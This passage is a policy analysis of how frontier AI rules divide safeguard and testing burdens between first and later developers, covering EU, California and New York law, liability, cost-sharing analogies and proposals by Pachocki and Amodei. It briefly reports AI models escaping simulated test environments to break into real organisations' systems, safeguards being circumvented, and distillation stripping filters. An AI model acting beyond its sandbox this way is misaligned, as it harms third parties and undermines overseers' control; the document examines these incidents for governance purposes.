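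Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. OpenAI did this for adding safeguards. A model reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This condition existed before Astra met it, but "many" is open to interpretation. Conditions for removing safeguards could be more exact. For future laboratory trials, METR gives a 15-percentage-point increase in novices' success as an example of a result that would change the assessment.

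Such trials are too slow to run for every release. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was under way, and setting it up took four people more than a year. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests developers can run on each model. A developer may then discover that a model already on sale needs stronger safeguards. These can take months to build, so METR recommends having them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

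### Working through an example

Anthropic made a change of this kind in September 2026, when it let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for security flaws, which the filters on Fable 5 had restricted. Fable 5.1 still blocks users from turning flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 5, a weaker model already on general sale, also allowed such searches. Anthropic compares the models' abilities in tests with safeguards off.

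| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source targets where the model took control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working attacks on Firefox, out of 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, is about as good as Opus 5 at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them. The figures therefore support relaxing the filter on finding flaws and keeping the one on exploiting them. A year without attacks by Fable 5 users couldn't have justified this distinction, because the filters covered both abilities.

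The comparison has a weakness, since Opus 5 is itself a recent and capable model. If Anthropic compared each model only with the one before, it could miss a gradual rise in the total risk. A regulator should also ask for a comparison with the tools available in 2023. It should check whether the two models found equally serious flaws, because one could find far more dangerous flaws at the same rate.

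Suppose the regulator and the company had agreed on two conditions beforehand. The share of attempts in which the new model finds flaws must be no more than 5 percentage points above Opus 5's, and the remaining filter must stop at least 99% of requests for working attacks, including requests disguised by skilled testers. The model meets the first condition because it scores slightly lower than Opus 5. Anthropic's public summary is encouraging on the second. Anthropic reports that its filters triggered consistently across the cyber capability tests and describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible. But outsiders would have to measure for themselves what percentage of these requests the filter stops.

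The company could then allow searches for verified security professionals, then for a tenth of its other users, and finally for everyone. At each step it would measure what share of the people who had searched for flaws went on to request an attack. If that share passed an agreed limit, the company would restore the filter. This would stop new searches, but people would still know about the flaws they had already found, so the early steps should include few people.

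Defenders would also benefit from the change. They could search their own code without applying for special access, and most companies were never part of Project Glasswing. A regulator that counted only the possible attacks would keep the filter for too long.

### Who should have to prove what?

A developer that wants to relax a precaution should normally have to justify doing so, because it has access to the model without its safeguards, knows how those safeguards work and makes money from the wider release. The same should apply to a later developer that cites a competitor's good record. That record comes from the competitor's model and safeguards, so the later developer should have to test its own.

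Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a danger doesn't exist. Every test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, since a better method might reveal more. If a regulator demanded certainty, every precaution would stay in place forever, and models would keep refusing legitimate requests from biologists and security staff. The regulator should instead ask for a serious attempt to find the danger, using methods that outsiders accept, and say what result would be good enough.

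The regulator should share the burden of proof. To impose or extend a costly precaution, it should have to point to evidence, such as a test of an unguarded model, or set a date by which it will obtain some. Otherwise a precaution against a risk that doesn't exist could stay in place indefinitely.

Several developers could share the cost of one trial, which weakens the objection that trials are too expensive. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, which is a lot for a small company, but METR says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

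The proof a regulator demands should depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. METR limits its proposal for twice-yearly trials to releases that are at least partly reversible, such as a closed model whose filters the developer can tighten later. The developer of an open-weight model can't act on a bad result that arrives after release, so it should need strong evidence beforehand. Reflection AI's trial of 20 people with no internet-only group would not be enough by itself. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

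## What do current laws ask of first and later developers?

The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York impose much the same duties on every developer they cover, whether or not it was the first to reach a dangerous capability. But coverage depends partly on computing power and, in the two states, also on revenue. A later developer can often build a similar model with less computing power, or while it is still a small company, and so avoid many of the duties.

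### Who the laws cover and what they require

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models match or exceed the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the EU presumes that a model's capabilities are advanced enough if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

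California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The full duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027.

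| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish information about new models, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
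| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above both of California's thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which requires an outside evaluation. California and New York dropped that requirement from their bills.

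The laws also differ on whether a developer may release a dangerous model. California doesn't prohibit it, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. A large developer there only has to review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. In the EU, most leading developers have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Meta chose not to sign in 2025, but developers that don't sign still have to comply with the Act by other means.

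California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. A first developer that makes strict promises therefore has more to comply with than a later developer that makes vague ones. The law doesn't forbid a framework from letting its developer weaken safeguards to match a rival's, so a company with such a provision could do this legally.

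California is strict with later developers in one respect. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it can leave out the risk from information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source such as a textbook, but not from another general-purpose AI model. Under this pre-AI baseline, a later developer can't leave out a risk just because a competitor's chatbot already provides the same information.

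The EU's Code can also add to later developers' obligations. Signatories often have to use state-of-the-art methods, so a better test or safeguard from the first developer can raise the standard for all of them. Signatories also have to reassess their frameworks if an accident or near miss with a similar model suggests that their own models may be unsafe.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, compares a model with the most advanced models at the time. Suppose a developer matches the best models of 2026 in 2028, when others are far ahead. Its model would be as useful to an attacker as the 2026 models were, but the EU's strictest rules might apply only if the developer had used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it or the Commission had designated it as posing systemic risk.

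### Can a later developer use another company's model as its reference?

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer doesn't have to get outside evaluators to test the model or, after release, give them free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and its report on the model. It still has to assess the risks, add appropriate safeguards and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

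Another company's model can serve as the reference, but only if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report
- the later developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards
- there is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

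A company needs detailed knowledge of the model it uses as a reference, which rules out most competitors' closed models. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, and about any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the trained parameters. OpenAI doesn't have the parameters of Anthropic's models, so it would struggle to use one as a reference. An open-weight model is a better candidate, although its developer may not have published enough about how it was made.

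The later model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. It must not create a materially different danger. The developer has to consider differences in safeguards, so it couldn't use a model with strong safeguards to justify releasing an equally capable one without them.

These conditions are much stricter than the competitor provisions in companies' frameworks, because the reference model's risks must be acceptable. The reduced duties mainly help established developers, which can compare a new model with their own earlier ones. The rules still leave some room for risk creep. A model from before July 2025 can be a reference without a full assessment, and if each new model could become the reference for the next, the minor increases in risk that developers are allowed to ignore could add up.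 If a reference model stops qualifying, the developer relying on it has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

### Security when a better open-weight model exists

Signatories to the Code have to protect a model from theft unless its capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one open-weight model. If the two are equally capable, the developer still has to protect the closed model.

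The first developer to reach a capability can't use this exemption, because no open-weight model has the capability yet. A later developer could qualify if its closed model was a year behind the best ones, since the leading open-weight models were only months behind them on cyber tasks in July 2026. The exemption makes sense for the same reason as Google DeepMind's provision on model theft, but the Code doesn't include a method for comparing models with different strengths. A thief might still want a model that is worse than an open-weight one overall but better at hacking.

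The exemption covers only security. The developer still needs suitable safeguards against misuse of its own service.

### How later developers can stay below the compute thresholds

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a capability that the first developer reached with 10²⁶ operations.

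| Time since the first model | Operations needed for the same capability | Compared with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | At California's and New York's, above the EU's |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Below California's and New York's, above the EU's |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Below all three |

At this rate, a later developer could match the first model after about 15 months while staying below the EU's threshold. It could do so below the American thresholds almost immediately. These figures will vary, because sixfold is an average and not every developer has access to the latest methods. A developer that wants to compete with the newest models may still need enough computing power to exceed the thresholds.

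Some leading models may already be below the American thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that its figure included reinforcement learning after pre-training. A commenter replied that training Mythos and Fable could still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

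If any of Anthropic's models crossed the threshold, SB 53 covers the company as a frontier developer. But the duties California sets for individual frontier models wouldn't apply to its models below the threshold, however capable they were. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would still be far above the EU's threshold.

A small model can also make up for less training by using more computing power when it answers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that used this method to perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The thresholds count the computing power used for training, so they miss this kind of improvement.

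Compute thresholds are useful because, before training starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will use, even if it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. But a much lower threshold would cover many harmless models, so regulators need another way to reach dangerous models that took little computing power to train.

The European Commission can designate such a model after considering its test results, autonomy and effect on the market, which the EU presumes to be high once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. CMS thinks the Commission could designate a model without evaluating it, but Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what else would prompt a designation. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt.

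The revenue test can also exempt a capable later developer from some duties. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework in California, though it would still have to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company could sell a powerful model for months before the full duties applied. The test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but attackers can misuse a powerful model whatever its developer's revenue. The EU has no revenue test, although the Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies.

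### US federal restrictions in 2026

The United States has no federal frontier AI law. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House considered requiring government review of models before release, but its June 2026 order only set up a voluntary programme. CSIS reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI.

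The US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had been released days earlier. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew the models completely because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic within weeks and those on GPT-5.6 a few days later, without officially explaining why.

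The restrictions also affected OpenAI, a later developer, which delayed a launch. Anthropic, however, faced a binding order and had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Neither measure could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. One such model, GLM-5.2, came out the same month, although it was less capable than Mythos Preview.

Anonymous officials suggested that the government acted because Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bailey objects that weaker models with the same vulnerability had been publicly available since October 2025. Treating Fable 5 differently could be justified, because the same flaw is more dangerous in a more capable model. But the government published no standard, so other developers couldn't tell which capabilities or safeguards would lead to a similar order.

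### Disclosure and the EU inquiries

In October 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had entered the systems of three organisations. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting.

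The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal cases in December, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip to January.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but CMS notes that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The tests at issue were supposed to stay in simulated environments but reached real companies by accident, so they don't clearly fit either category.

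Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, but the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent questions. The break-ins were serious enough to justify questions, so this doesn't mean that the EU is punishing the companies for being open. However, if another company had kept a similar incident secret, the AI Office might not have known to ask about it.

This can make hiding an incident cheaper than reporting it. Suppose a company that reports an incident has a 50% chance of a €100 million fine, for an expected cost of €50 million. If it hides the incident, it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined €300 million, for an expected cost of €30 million. Hiding would become more expensive than reporting if the regulator raised the chance of detection above 1 in 6 or the fine above €500 million. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of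 wrongdoing, but the Code doesn't rule out a fine for a company that reports one.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the reporting rules in California's SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's hack. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called the omission a mistake. Most incidents that developers have to report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so it leaves out many near misses.

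### Liability when several developers contribute to one harm

Victims can also sue developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislators traded away liability provisions while negotiating SB 53, so victims there would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

A victim usually has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. Developers can therefore make the marginal risk argument in court. If attackers could have used either of two unguarded models to shut down a hospital's network, each developer can argue that the attack would have happened without its model.

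Courts faced a similar problem with asbestos. Many workers had breathed fibres from several manufacturers' products over decades and couldn't prove whose fibres had made them ill. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court upheld a verdict against several manufacturers for one worker's illness. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's Supreme Court ruled that workers with cancer have to show that they were exposed to a company's product and that the exposure was a substantial factor in their risk. They don't have to trace the particular fibres that caused the cancer.

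If courts treated AI the same way, a later developer couldn't escape liability just because a similar model was already available. But asbestos fibres from many products accumulate in one person's lungs, whereas an attacker may use only one model. If records show which model it was, there is little reason to hold another developer liable for offering a similar one. The comparison with asbestos is closer when an attacker combines models, as in the Mexican government hack. It may also help a victim when the attacker uses an open-weight model and leaves no record of which one, but the victim could still lose if they can't connect any particular model to the attack.

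Developers would also argue that the attacker, who chose to commit a crime, is the one responsible. Kierans and colleagues propose a rule like the nuclear industry's, under which operators who fail to provide adequate security can be liable for harm caused by other people. American courts haven't established such a rule for AI developers.

A later developer can't rely on the defense that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found that a tugboat should have had a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly didn't. A radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. When the first developer publishes a cheap and effective safeguard, later developers have a harder time arguing that they couldn't reasonably have used it.

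The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may help a first developer facing a new danger, but it would be harder for a later developer to use once the first had published its findings. The directive covers harm to individuals, so an injured patient could claim but the hospital couldn't recover its own losses.

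### Does weakening a safeguard increase liability?

A developer that acknowledges a risk and later weakens its safeguards against it would probably face greater liability in an American negligence case. The victim has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable precautions. The developer's warnings are evidence that it foresaw the danger, and its earlier safeguards are evidence that it could have prevented the harm. If it consciously ignored a known danger, a court may also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In some asbestos cases, victims used letters from the 1930s to argue that executives had known about the danger and kept quiet.

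US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents victims from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. This lets companies improve their products without creating evidence against themselves. The rule doesn't protect a company that removed a safeguard before the accident.

OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction in its safeguards that it makes in response to a competitor, and a victim could use that announcement against it in court. But a public record could also help OpenAI if it included good evidence that the safeguard didn't work or that a weaker one was enough. Pointing to a less careful competitor would be a much weaker defence.

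Avoiding evidence of a danger wouldn't necessarily protect a company from liability. In *Borel*, the court expected manufacturers to test their products for dangers and to know what an expert would know about them. A court that applied this standard to AI could expect a later developer to know the results of the first developer's published tests.

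## How could rules share the burden between first and later developers?

The fairest design would give every developer the same duties once its model reaches a dangerous capability, and make later developers pay part of what the first one spent on tests and safeguards. Pesticide and chemical regulators already split costs roughly this way. The main AI proposals of late 2026 restrain the leading companies more than those a year or two behind them.

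### Four ways to set the duties

| Design | Who pays | What a later developer must show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties at a given capability | Every developer that reaches it | What its own model can do without safeguards, and that its safeguards work | Developers avoid finding out that they have reached the threshold |
| Lighter duties below the frontier | Mostly the leading developers | That its model is well behind the best ones | The frontier moves on, and dangerous models fall under the lighter rules |
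| Fixed pre-AI baseline | Every developer whose model adds danger compared with, for example, 2023 | How much its model helps compared with the tools of 2023 | Developers pay for safeguards that no longer stop anyone |
| Ceiling on the risk from all developers | Depends on how the regulator divides the allowance | That its release fits under the ceiling | Nobody can measure the total, or early developers use up the allowance |

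If duties depend on capability alone, a rival's earlier release doesn't change them. In the hospital example, the later developer would need safeguards as strong as the first developer's, so it couldn't raise attacks from 2 to 17 a year by leaving them out. It is hard to decide when a model has reached the capability threshold, because a developer facing expensive duties has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't. Outside testers would help with this. The regulator would also need to raise the threshold for all developers at once when defenders have repaired their systems.

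Lighter duties for models behind the frontier cost small developers less. Tse and colleagues recommend them for open-weight models because a model that only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible adds little risk. But their framework sets some limits that stay fixed as the frontier advances. Developers sort their models into green (full release), yellow (staged or restricted release) and red (no release) zones, and a model well behind the frontier could still belong in the red zone.

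The two parts of the framework can conflict, because the lighter rules call for simpler tests and a developer might need the more intensive ones to discover that its model is in the red zone. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to retest after a material change in the model or its release, and to review periodically whether rising capabilities have shifted the threshold. A regulator could go further and require a full set of dangerous-capability tests for any model that matches a past frontier model known to be dangerous.

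A fixed pre-AI baseline keeps the standard from slipping, but the comparison gets harder to make every year. Search engines now include AI-written answers, so people with "only the internet" in 2026 have more help than such people had in 2023. To keep this baseline, a regulator would have to preserve results from people who worked without AI and reuse them in later trials.

A ceiling on total risk most directly addresses small increases that add up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule as probably the ideal, though hard to carry out well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe.

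That maximum applies to each company separately, so the total risk still depends on how many companies there are. If five companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 45%. To keep their combined risk at 1% a month, the limit for each company would have to be about 0.2%.

The regulator would then have to divide the allowance. If it capped attacks on the hospital's network at 10 a year and each model with safeguards added 2, it could allow five models but would have to refuse a sixth, however careful the developer was. Refusing latecomers would reverse the present imbalance, but it would also give developers another reason to race for a place under the cap. The regulator could instead tighten everyone's safeguards when a new company arrives, or auction the places.

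Equal duties at a given capability level look the most practical of the four designs, because a regulator can test one model more easily than it can add up the risk from all models together. But the first developer would still pay to discover the danger and design the tests.

### How other regulators deal with copies

Makers of generic drugs don't have to repeat the original maker's clinical trials. Under the US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company normally has to show that its drug has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that the body absorbs it in much the same way. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' absorption usually has to fall between 80% and 125%. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then relies on its earlier finding that the original is safe and effective.

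The generic maker doesn't pay the originator for the trials, but the originator gets a period without competition. When a drug contains a new active ingredient, generic makers generally can't apply for five years, or four if they challenge a patent, and patents can keep them out for longer. Copies of biological drugs, which come from living cells, are never identical to the original. Their makers have to show that the copy is highly similar, with no clinically meaningful differences. The originator of a biological drug gets 12 years of exclusivity.

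Under US pesticide law, a company that registers a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its safety data for 10 years. Other companies can then rely on the data, but until 15 years after the first company submitted it, they must offer to compensate that company. If the companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. The regulator doesn't have to delay the later product during the dispute.

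The EU's chemicals law, REACH, generally requires companies to register any substance they manufacture or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Companies registering the same substance normally do so jointly. They must share existing results from tests on vertebrate animals instead of repeating them, and divide the costs fairly, transparently and without discrimination. A company pays only for the information its own registration requires. Companies that handle larger quantities need more information, so a small importer can owe much less than a large manufacturer.

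### What would carry over to AI

Testing materials would be well suited to sharing between developers, because they are expensive to produce and cheap to reuse. They include test questions, laboratory instructions and results from people who worked without AI. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices, for example, cost $1.9 million. Suppose one developer had paid for it and three others later reached the same capability. The second would pay the first $950,000. The third would pay about $633,000, split between the first two, and the fourth would pay $475,000, split among the other three. Each of the four would then have paid a net $475,000.

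One AI model's test results would not carry over to a later developer's model. The FDA can rely on the original drug's trials when it reviews a generic because both contain the same active ingredient, but two AI models with the same score on one biology test may differ greatly on another. AI models are more like biological drugs, whose copies are similar but not identical. Even that comparison overstates how well one model's results apply to another, because nobody has found a measurement that reliably predicts whether two models are equally dangerous. A later developer should therefore run the shared tests on its own model.

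The biggest difference between generic drugs and copied AI models is in their safeguards. A generic contains whatever made the original safe, whereas a developer can copy a model's abilities through distillation and leave out its filters. Drug regulation has a precedent for safeguards that are separate from the product. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, so US patients can get it only through iPLEDGE, a safety programme that requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant. Makers of generic isotretinoin have to take part too. Similarly, an AI regulator could require later developers to match the first developer's level of protection but let them choose how.

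A long exclusivity period would work badly for AI. Later developers can catch up within months, so a five-year wait would span many generations of models. Exclusivity would also make being first far more valuable, and developers already rush because they fear their rivals.

Payment avoids that problem but can discourage care if the regulator charges for the wrong thing. In the earlier two-developer example, safeguards cost 2 to design and 1 to run, and a later developer earns 12 if it leaves them out while its rival is careful. The table shows what each developer earns when both are careful, and how much more the later one could earn by leaving out safeguards.

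| Payment for the design | First developer earns | Later developer earns | Later developer's gain from carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| The first publishes its design free of charge | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| The later developer pays half if it uses the design | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The later developer pays half whether or not it uses the design | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Charging a later developer for using a safeguard splits the cost fairly, but gives it more reason to leave the safeguard out than if the safeguard were published for free. Charging it for reaching the capability removes this extra incentive, because the developer owes the fee whether or not it uses the safeguard. It would still gain 3 by being careless, though, so the regulator would have to require safeguards as well as payment.

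A right to payment could also lead the first developer to keep its methods secret until somebody paid. Pesticide regulators know which studies a company has cited, but an AI developer can take an idea from a published paper without anybody knowing how much it helped. A simpler rule would limit payment to specific items, such as a trial or a set of test questions, and require the first developer to make them available.

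Lifland and colleagues suggest another rule that would share the burden without payments between companies. Each company would have to devote a minimum share of its computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety work and publish almost all the code and results. They chose publication mainly because it makes cheating easier to spot. Publication would also let every company reuse the others' work, and later developers would have to contribute some of their own.

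### Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

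The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. This loss is also called log-perplexity. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

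A loss limit would be harder for later developers to escape than a compute threshold. A later developer can stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently, but an equally good model will have about the same loss as the first developer's. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who preferred perplexity to compute alone for a similar reason. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

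Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 96. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.7. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies.

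In his reply on 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and behave as its developer wants. This stage can add considerable capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

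According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods could leak to other developers, or let a company catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted. They think reinforcement learning might be enough to turn existing models into AI researchers better than any human.

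A developer could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in the text. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party decides who has complied, though Pachocki didn't name one.

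In principle the same limit would apply to every developer that adopted it, but the leader would reach it first and have to stop while the others kept going. If the leader was six months ahead and the limit lasted six months, its closest rival could catch up without slowing down. Every developer would benefit when research met the milestone and the limit was lifted, so the proposal would also need a way to share the cost of that research. Because the proposal is voluntary, it wouldn't bind a later developer that never signed up.

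### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in his essay of 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block releases and internal training
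- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's
- a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
- capability thresholds beyond which a company can't train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

These duties would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so his law would probably bind a close follower as strictly as the leader. A company two years behind might escape it, even after its model reached a capability that was dangerous when the leader's model reached it. Congress could fix this by also covering any model that reaches a listed dangerous capability, even if other models reached it years earlier.

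The waiting period could also favour later developers, depending on how Congress worded it. "Significantly more capable" could mean better than the company's own last model, in which case every company would have to wait each time it made a big advance. If it meant better than every existing model, only the first developer would wait.

Anthropic's voluntary version takes the second approach. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. For a company three months ahead, 14 days is about 15% of its lead. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes to require by law would take up most or all of that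 lead, so a leader would have good reason to insist that its followers wait as well.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. Liability would give a later developer a reason to be careful even if it was too far behind for the federal law to cover. Mowshowitz also supported Amodei's view that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

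### The Anthropic draft bill

Six weeks earlier, on 16 October, Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would have given the government much less power than Amodei's November principles. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

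Critics of Anthropic's draft bill preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, while overriding some state laws.

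These grounds for blocking a model don't depend on who was first to reach the capability. A later developer could still make the marginal risk argument that attackers already have a similar model, so blocking its own would protect nobody. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from letting the release go ahead. To treat first and later developers equally, Congress could instruct courts to ignore similar models unless someone has shown that their risks are acceptable.

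Sharing the burden also depends on which developers the rules cover. The draft turned ideas from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* into legislative language. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), those ideas included mandatory testing above a compute threshold. A later developer could often avoid this testing by training more efficiently. Anthropic also wanted companies to have a way to report distillation attacks to a government agency, which could help officials find later developers that had copied a model's abilities without its safeguards.

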